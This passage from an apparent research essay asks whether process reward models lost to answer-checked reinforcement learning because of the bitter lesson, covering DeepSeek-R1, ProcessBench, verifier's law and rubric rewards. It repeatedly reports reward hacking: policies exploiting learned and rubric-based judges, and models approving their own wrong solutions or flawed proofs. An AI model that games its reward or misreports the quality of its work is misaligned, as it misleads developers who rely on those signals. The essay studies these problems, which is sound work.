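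This is the best support for the idea that step labels contain human assumptions about reasoning, in this case that good reasoning never goes wrong. But developers could tell labellers to give credit for steps that successfully correct earlier mistakes. The problem is with one labelling scheme, and a better scheme would still use human judgments of steps.

### Whether step labels stopped helping

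The evidence for the second premise is strong for selecting finished solutions, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but weak for training, where the DeepMind team's PRM showed no clear advantage.

DeepSeek left PRMs out of R1 partly because its researchers found it hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a given step was correct. Automatic labelling might not be good enough, and manual labelling would not scale. They also expected a policy to hack any learned PRM, and retraining the PRM would use more computation and complicate the training process. They agreed that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and guiding search, but in their large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

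Most of these are practical objections. The remark about manual labelling comes close to Sutton's concern, because people cannot produce labels as fast as computers can produce attempts. But expecting a limit is different from observing one, and DeepSeek published no figures from its PRM experiments. It also cautioned that its failure did not mean the approach could not work.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, come closer to showing that PRMs had stopped being useful. They sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from R1 and from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024. They then compared choosing the most common answer with choosing the solution that a 72-billion-parameter PRM scored highest. With 64 solutions, the two methods tied in all six comparisons. With fewer, sometimes one did slightly better and sometimes the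 other.

These competitions have few problems, so a single one changes the score by at least three points. The PRM may also have been poor at judging long, self-correcting solutions because it was trained on other kinds of solutions. Like the one in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the experiment tested methods for selecting answers, not for training models.

Feng and colleagues also asked whether a model needs step labels to learn to judge steps. They used ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model looks for the earliest error in a worked solution or reports that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, averaged over four problem sets.

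| Model | Kind of model | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trained to imitate R1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Smaller PRM, trained on OpenAI's human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 49.3 |

Both reasoning models beat the best PRM. Feng and colleagues describe them as products of pure reinforcement learning, which is wrong for R1, since it also went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. This matters because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitating R1 and had no reinforcement learning, scored far above the ordinary chat model of the same size. Reasoning models can also write out a long analysis before giving a verdict, while these PRMs produce scores directly. Size does not explain QwQ-32B's result,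 since it has fewer than half as many parameters as the largest PRM.

A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems, without step-level supervision, and tested it during training. It became better at both solving problems and finding errors. On the two easier sets of problems, error-finding improved sharply in the first 80 training steps, ahead of solution accuracy. Some of that early rise might come from the base model learning to follow the test's instructions, but the later gains are harder to explain that way.

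Solving problems and judging solutions are clearly related skills. R1 judged 82% of the ProcessBench solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. This fits the earlier DeepMind finding that a reward model trained only on answers learned to agree with human step labels. If practice at getting answers right also teaches a model to recognise bad steps, that would weaken the case for human step labels, even if the labels never did any harm. This differs from the bitter lesson's usual story, in which built-in knowledge hinders progress.

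Models are also unreliable at checking their own solutions to hard problems, where the skill would be most useful. Feng and colleagues had each model grade its own attempts at such problems. On one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 attempts, but only 2 of those 55 were correct. R1 approved 39 of its attempts at the same problem, of which 10 were correct. The researchers suggested addressing this with more reinforcement learning, or with joint training that includes detailed feedback on steps.

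### Rules and learned models

In the change of 2025, DeepSeek distinguished between learned rewards and rule-based rewards, rather than between scoring steps and scoring answers. For reasoning tasks, it used rewards computed by rules and rejected learned reward models, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

The clearest case of reward hacking that DeepSeek documented involved a reward for the final response, not for individual steps. When the team trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. This outcome reward was hackable for the usual reason, which is that it came from a learned model.

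*VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of feedback, also argues that PRMs have this weakness because they are learned models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards are easier to hack if developers specify them badly.

DeepSeek reported that a language model can also resist hacking when it only has to compare a short answer with a reference answer, so whether a judge is a rule or a learned model doesn't fully determine how easily it can be hacked. The Kimi team trained a reward model to make the same comparison for answers that can be phrased in many ways. Both judges are learned, but they have a reference for the correct result. A PRM usually has no such reference for each step and has to estimate whether the step is sound.

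This suggests a cause other than the bitter lesson. If PRMs lost because policies could exploit them, the reward's reliability mattered most, and the human origin of the labels was secondary. A program that could verify every step of a solution would meet DeepSeek's main objection and still give feedback on steps. An outcome reward model trained without step labels would not meet that objection, because policies could exploit it too.

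### The missing comparison

The last premise is that answer-checked training overtook step labels because it made better use of computation. R1-Zero outperformed DeepSeek-V3 from the same starting point, which is good evidence that answer-checked training can outperform conventional training for reasoning. But DeepSeek-V3 was not trained with a PRM at the same scale, so the result does not show that answer checking outperforms step labels when both are used at that scale.

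The closest thing to a fair comparison is *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), which trained a very small Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, using GRPO and identical settings for every kind of reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

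| Reward | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

Rewarding steps did better by ten points. Both rewards were rules, so the experiment separates the effect of rewarding steps from the effect of using a learned model. It suggests that the problems with PRMs do not come from rewarding steps as such. The process reward here is also more prescriptive than a typical step label, because it gives nothing for a valid calculation that is not in the reference solution. The model still did better, even though this reward pushed it towards one person's method.

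This result need not count against the bitter lesson. Under Sutton's pattern, built-in knowledge helps when computation is scarce, and these runs lasted 580 steps on a single GPU, with a model more than a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base. The gain in accuracy also did not clearly come from better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues claim higher step validity for the process-only model in their abstract, but when they checked 45 questions in detail, only 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model.

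There is no known frontier-scale comparison of PRM-based and answer-checked training at equal compute. A fair one would use the same base model and questions for both methods, and would count the compute used to run and retrain the PRM. It would also have to test several amounts of compute, since the bitter lesson is about which method gains more as computation grows. DeepSeek's remark that PRMs were not worth their extra computation is the closest substitute, but without the figures, no one can tell whether more compute would have widened or closed the gap.

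## Whether answer-checked training scales with computation or with human work

Even without a frontier-scale comparison with PRMs, researchers can test the bitter lesson on answer-checked training alone. They can measure how much the method improves with more computation and how much new human work each improvement takes.

### How far more computation helps

The computation used for this kind of training has grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that reinforcement learning computation increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. They also put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

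The team used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what such spending buys. In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update. They set aside another 1,000 problems and used them to measure the model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that reach the right answer, every 100 steps. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

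pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply it improves. With B = 2, close to the 2.01 fitted for the team's best recipe, a model has made 50% of its gain at M, 80% at 2M, 94% at 4M and 98% at 8M, so each doubling past M uses more computation than the last and adds a smaller gain.

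That recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61 for the small model, with an error margin of about 0.02. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000, the later results stayed close to the extrapolated curve.

Several of the findings fit the bitter lesson. Small batches did better early on, but larger ones overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the small model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues warned that a method that looks better on a small compute budget can turn out worse on a large one. That warning applies to Palandye and colleagues' small experiment, in which rewarding steps worked better.

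But every recipe in the study rewarded answers. The team left denser rewards for future work, so there is no PRM curve to show whether a PRM would have a lower or higher ceiling.

Sutton praised search and learning because they seem to scale without limit. The curve here flattens at 0.61, but that ceiling holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Developers can raise it with more computation, by using a larger model or allowing longer solutions. Engineering can also raise it. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, though it made little difference to the small model in the final one. To judge the role of human work, it would be most useful to know how far new problems raise the ceiling, but the team left scaling laws for training data to later research. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) instead studies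 how best to scale the computation used for sampling attempts.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more pessimistic about the returns. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. He argued that developers could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. For example, multiplying R1-Zero's reinforcement learning by 27 would make it as expensive as pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the scaling data is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

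### What one bit can teach

Ord has also argued that a right-or-wrong reward gives a model very little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he measured that information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, learning the next token provides at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already guess a lot from the context. In answer-checked training, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. That result provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than Ord's estimate for pretraining. An agent might write a million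 tokens per attempt, which would make the gap a hundred times wider.

An attempt provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits of information because it is so unexpected, while a failure provides about 0.015, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. GRPO can lose even this, because if a model makes 16 attempts at such a problem, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail and the model learns nothing from it.

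Even a long run of answer-checked training provides little information through its rewards. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its accuracy rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Ord estimated that GPT-4's training text was about 10 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, that text contains nearly six million times as much information as R1-Zero's rewards. Those rewards were still enough to make R1-Zero about five times as accurate on AIME.

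*STRIDE* (2026), a paper on giving models verbal feedback on each step, states the limit formally. A reward cannot carry more information about correct reasoning than its entropy, which is at most one bit for a reward of 1 or 0. Attempts with different mistakes all get the same 0, so the reward cannot show where a mistake happened or why.

Step labels may add less information than one would expect. If a step counts as correct only when every earlier step is correct, a labeller can mark a four-step solution in five ways, depending on where the first error comes, if there is one. Those five markings carry at most 2.3 bits. A 100-step solution has 101 possible markings, which carry at most 6.7 bits, while separate judgments of each step could provide up to 100 bits.

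Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked nearly always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops that last point into the best reply to the argument. It argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with solving a particular kind of problem, while a reward for correct answers contains few bits but they all concern the task. The essay also points out that developers can fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts, which gives it a signal at every token. If the amount of feedback were decisive, this should easily beat reinforcement learning,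 but in practice it does worse. The comparison is imperfect because this kind of fine-tuning usually ignores failed attempts, which reinforcement learning also uses. The essay is also openly speculative and reports no experiments of its own.

It also concedes that a few well-aimed bits of information can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task, but could not teach a model a language from nothing. Developers therefore increasingly add a stage called mid-training. Someone has to collect or generate more text that resembles the target task, and the model is trained to predict it until it succeeds at the task often enough to learn from its rewards.

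The essay also restates the bitter lesson in statistical terms. With more data and computation, random noise averages out but systematic error remains, so methods with little systematic error should perform better in the long run, even if they are too noisy to work well at first. This favours outcome rewards over PRMs, because an outcome reward is a noisy guide to any single step, while a PRM can make the same misjudgement every time. But if developers want sound reasoning rather than just correct answers, an answer checker also has a systematic error that more attempts will not correct, since it always passes solutions in which mistakes cancel out.

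### New abilities or better use of old ones

So few bits may achieve so much because the base model already has most of the abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

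An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve one measure and harm the other:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they already had, but left them unable to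 find some others. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new solutions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that base models often reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

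They therefore counted a problem as solved only if some attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked the reasoning in each solution several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed clearly ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The lead was smaller on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva. In programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, another trained model stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. That starting model had already been trained to imitate R1.

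Neither team's check of the reasoning is conclusive. Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves, but could confirm sound reasoning on only five of the hardest AIME problems for the base model and four for the trained one. Wen and colleagues checked many more solutions, but relied on a model to judge them and inspected only selected cases by hand.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. One of the programming models Yue's team tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 2,000 steps and learned solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Yue's team also suggested that continued scaling might overcome the limit.

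Another possible obstacle arises when every attempt in a group fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary answer-checked training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then added a little outside help in three rounds. In each round, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, picked 20 of them, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models.

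So worked solutions to about 60 problems, together with a better choice of training problems, moved a limit that answer checking had not moved by itself. The objection about lucky guesses applies to this measure too. The result does not clearly support either side, because the solutions brought in outside knowledge but most of the training still consisted of the model's own attempts.

The dispute bears on the bitter lesson mainly because it concerns where a model's knowledge comes from. The scaling curves measure average accuracy, which can rise whether a model learns new solutions or finds old ones more reliably. But if Yue's team is right, the base model largely determines how high that accuracy can rise, and the base model's abilities come mostly from human text.

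### What people still supply

Human text is by far the largest human contribution to a reasoning model, but it does not distinguish the two methods, because a model trained with step labels needs it as well. Answer-checked training also needs problems and some way of checking the results. *DeepSeek-R1* lists these kinds of reasoning question in its data supplement:

| Kind of question | Number | What the checker looks at |
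|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Whether the answer matches a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Whether the program passes a set of tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Whether the model chose the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Whether the option or number is correct |

People wrote most of these questions for other purposes. The mathematics questions come from exams and competitions, and the programming questions resemble those on competition websites. DeepSeek got much of its answer key with little effort because teachers and contest organisers had already produced it.

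The supplement also describes 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, which DeepSeek took from problems programmers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task includes a description of the bug, the faulty code and a set of tests, at least some of which the code fails. Each task is a simple training environment, meaning a setting in which a model can act and a way to score the result. An agent that has to use several programs or deal with customers needs a more elaborate environment. Someone has to build and maintain that environment and decide what counts as success.

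### How far one answer goes

In R1-Zero's training, one answer was enough to grade dozens of attempts, though the figures disagree on how many. The run graded 5.3 million attempts (512 in each of 10,400 updates), or about 67 for each of the 80,000 questions in the table. DeepSeek also states that the run went through its questions 1.6 times. At 16 attempts per question each time, that gives only about 26 attempts per question and implies a set of about 208,000 questions.

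Khatri and colleagues reused their training problems much more. Their longest run had 7,400 updates with a batch size of 2,048. If that batch size counts attempts, as the study's standard batch size does, the model made about 15 million attempts at 52,000 problems, or nearly 300 per problem.

A PRM also reuses its labels, so it would be unfair to compare these figures with a single use of each step label. Once trained on the 800,000 labels in PRM800K, a PRM could have scored all of R1-Zero's attempts, which works out to seven attempts per human label. Answer keys cover roughly four to ten times as many attempts per human answer, but the same PRM could score another five million attempts without new labels. The more important difference is how long each signal stays reliable while a policy trains against it.

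A reference answer, such as 77 for the sum of the primes below 20, stays correct however the policy words its solution and however capable it becomes. But a PRM's scores become less trustworthy as the policy changes, and people may have to label new solutions to correct them.

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests how large the difference can be. R1-Zero trained against its answer checker for 10,400 steps, while R1 trained against helpfulness and safety models for only 400 steps because of the risk of reward hacking. The comparison is indirect because those models did not score individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek gave no estimate of how many new labels a PRM would need during a run as long as R1-Zero's. That number would show more clearly than any count of attempts which method depends more on people.

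A problem with a fixed answer teaches a model little once the model solves it on nearly every attempt. ScaleRL permanently drops any problem that the model gets right at least 90% of the time. The model then needs harder problems to keep improving, and fewer people can write those. More computation can therefore increase the demand for human work, even when the checker makes no mistakes.

### Who decides what a model practises on

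Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed sees this dependence as a basic weakness. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang asked whether synthetic data, generated by programs or models, might count as a general method that uses computation. Javed replied that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. He asked who would generate it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, experts would have to work out what the right training data looks like before anyone could generate it, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for that work.

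Huang countered that newer self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. Javed answered that engineers build the simulator and correct it where it differs from reality, so the system still depends on people to learn. He does not object to simulators that agents learn themselves, because an agent can correct its own simulator when experience proves it wrong. Sutton added that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, which includes other people's minds.

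The argument is weaker for mathematics and programming than for most other work. Arithmetic in a training problem is the same as arithmetic anywhere else, and a model can run its code on the same compiler programmers use. But a model trained with a simulated customer can learn only about the behaviour the designers included. Javed's question about the engineers applies in both cases, since people choose the tasks. But if one environment can support thousands of useful attempts, human work grows much more slowly than computation, which is close to what Sutton asks for.

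Developers can also use models for part of the work. For R1's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition websites, Codeforces and AtCoder, whose test cases are not public. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate tests, including large inputs designed to make inefficient solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then used submissions known to be correct to eliminate invalid tests, and selected from the rest those that exposed faults in submissions known to be wrong.

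Writing tests for that many problems by hand would have been slow, so using the model saved a lot of human work. But people still wrote the problems, and DeepSeek needed existing submissions to tell good tests from bad ones, which a new problem doesn't have. Programs can generate the questions and work out the correct answers for some kinds of task, such as the number puzzles and code-output questions in DeepSeek's logic set.

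## The argument that cheap answer checkers explain the change

The rival explanation accepts everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot reported about mathematics and programming, but disputes what follows from it:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt, and a long run makes millions of attempts.
2. For mathematics problems with a definite answer, and for code with tests, a short program can give reliable verdicts quickly and at almost no cost.
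3. Most other work has no such program.
4. So the results of 2025 show how much a good answer checker is worth. They are weak evidence that outcome rewards beat step labels in general.

Cheap answer checkers also let developers turn more computation into more training, so this explanation overlaps a good deal with the one based on computation. The two lead to different predictions for tasks that have no checker. If computation was the main cause, outcome rewards should spread to those tasks as computers improve, whereas if the checker was, training on them should stall early or require human judgment of the work again.

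### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this view its best-known form in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Under verifier's law, the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

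Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions. The table applies them to four tasks.

| Condition | Contest problem with a numerical answer | Written proof | Legal memo | Slow biology experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, apart from how much detail a proof needs | Only in part | Usually, if the experiment is well designed |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, with an answer key | No, for a human reader | No | No: weeks or months |
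| Many solutions can go through at once | Yes | Only with an automatic grader | Only with an automatic grader | Only as far as laboratory space allows |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | For the answer, yes; for the reasoning, no | Depends on the grader | Often not: confident prose can hide a weak argument | Fairly well, with repeated measurements |
| It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem | No: right or wrong | Roughly, with partial credit | Roughly, and lawyers will differ | Often, by the size of the effect |

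The contest problem is easy to verify largely because somebody has already solved it. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Some problems don't need a key. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, so Google's AlphaEvolve, which he describes as clever guess-and-check, can search for better solutions than anyone has found.

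Speed matters even when the result is objective. A laboratory running 1,000 of the month-long biology experiments at a time would need more than 440 years to check as many attempts as R1-Zero made. A senior lawyer could read the legal memo in an hour, but another lawyer might reasonably prefer a different argument, so reading memos faster would not settle what to reward.

Wei's evidence for verifier's law is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them so far. But he notes that benchmarks that are hard to check "would struggle to become popular", so there are very few to compare these with. Nobody has measured whether ease of training is proportional to ease of verification, as the law claims. The fifth condition, that answers can be ranked by quality, seems less important than the others, since R1-Zero learned well from an accuracy reward that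 could not rank two wrong answers. Verifier's law is best read as a plausible rule of thumb with a good explanation, which is that quick, accurate checks allow many useful training updates.

### DeepSeek's limits without a reliable reward

DeepSeek's own conclusions support the checker argument. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to work on any task that a verifier can evaluate well, however hard the task is for people. It also warned that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling the method to them was an open problem. For such tasks, it had people create examples for supervised fine-tuning and used learned preference rewards only in R1's final 400 steps, to limit reward hacking.

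DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward carefully. DeepSeek-V3 judged 66,000 pairs of responses four times each, with the order shuffled. The team kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality and balanced the lengths of the better and worse responses. The reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It was therefore an outcome reward with cheap, machine-made labels, and the policy still learned to exploit it. DeepSeek had computation to spare at that point but lacked a reward that the policy would not exploit when trained with more of it.

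Software engineering is a smaller test of the same idea. Automated tests can check a repair to a large program about as objectively as they check a contest solution, but they take much longer to run. DeepSeek said this was why it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek-V3 there. Faster computers would help, so slow checking is a weaker objection to the bitter lesson than unreliable checking.

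### Proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test of what happens without an answer checker, because the question usually gives the conclusion, so a grader has to judge the steps. In November 2025, ten months after R1, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described how DeepSeek trained a model to write and grade proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

They pointed out the familiar problem that wrong reasoning can reach right answers, and added that many theorems have no numerical answer to check. They also found that models trained on final answers often mark proofs with obvious flaws as valid, much as Feng and colleagues' models marked their own wrong solutions to hard problems as correct.

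The team began by collecting 17,503 proof problems from contests and having a model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. Reinforcement learning trained another model, the verifier, to describe the problems in a proof and predict the experts' score. If the format was right, its reward was

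1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward has the same weakness as an answer checker, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the errors it listed. So experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although the meta-verifier itself measured that improvement.

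The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer. At first, the writer tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high if the writer's own score for the proof matches the verifier's and its analysis is sound. If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives every analysis full marks, the rewards are as follows:

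| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot prove a theorem does better if it says so than if it presents a flawed proof as correct. It does better still if it finds and fixes the flaw before finishing.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, so DeepSeek needed new labels. How it produced them is the part of the work that matters most for the bitter lesson. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every reported problem several times. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the checks confirmed none of the reported problems, it got a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or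 sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These scores took a lot of computation. The model started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

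Experts graded the contest proofs, so those results do not depend on the verifier's scores. The model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs. DeepSeek did not train the same base model on final answers alone for comparison, so the contest results show that training with graded proofs can work but not how much the grading added.

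The steps of a proof are the finished product, so the verifier checks all of them for faults and then gives the whole proof one score. DeepSeek had brought back judgment of the reasoning, but not separate credit for each step.

### Open-ended answers

Medical advice and scientific explanations have less definite standards than proofs. Developers increasingly train on them with rubric rewards, in which a language model grades a response against a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed one version at the data company Scale AI. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, they point out that an answer checker is a rubric with only one criterion, which a program can test.

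They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each one from a reference answer. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The published rubric is roughly this:

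| Criterion | Weight | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | A step |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | The conclusion |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | The reasoning |
| Shows that the formula gives 780, before adjusting the dose | 3 | A step |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | A step |
| Notes that the patient's condition is severe | 2 | A step |
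| Fails to mention the danger of overcorrection | −1 | An omission |

This rubric scores both the reasoning and the conclusion, with most of the weight on the reasoning. That protects against lucky guesses, but it also lets a well-reasoned response with a wrong recommendation outscore a correct recommendation given without reasoning. A response that applied the formula, used the patient's data and then recommended all 780 mEq at once would earn 8 points and lose 1, while a bare recommendation of 150 mEq would earn 5 at most. In training, the team used simpler weights that could reverse that order. The policy receives one number for the whole response, as it does with an answer checker.

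Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested its medical responses on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 of these and tested on another 1,000:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
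| Judge rates the response from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method gained 12 points over the simple rating. Using a reference answer without a rubric gained nearly 8. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones when the model had a reference answer, but clearly worse when it did not. This suggests that computation can do much of the work of writing criteria, but still needs a trustworthy source for their content.

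One weakness of the evaluation is that GPT-4o-mini graded responses both during training and in the main HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored higher in both. The team's best method also beat the simple rating by about 7%, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test. A grader's preferences could not inflate that result, but the gain is much smaller than the 31% on HealthBench.

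### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Scale AI, tested how much of the reward in this kind of training is real. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

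Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now rewarded the policy for meeting but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members rejected 65 of them, the rate would be 65%.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
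|---|---|---|---|
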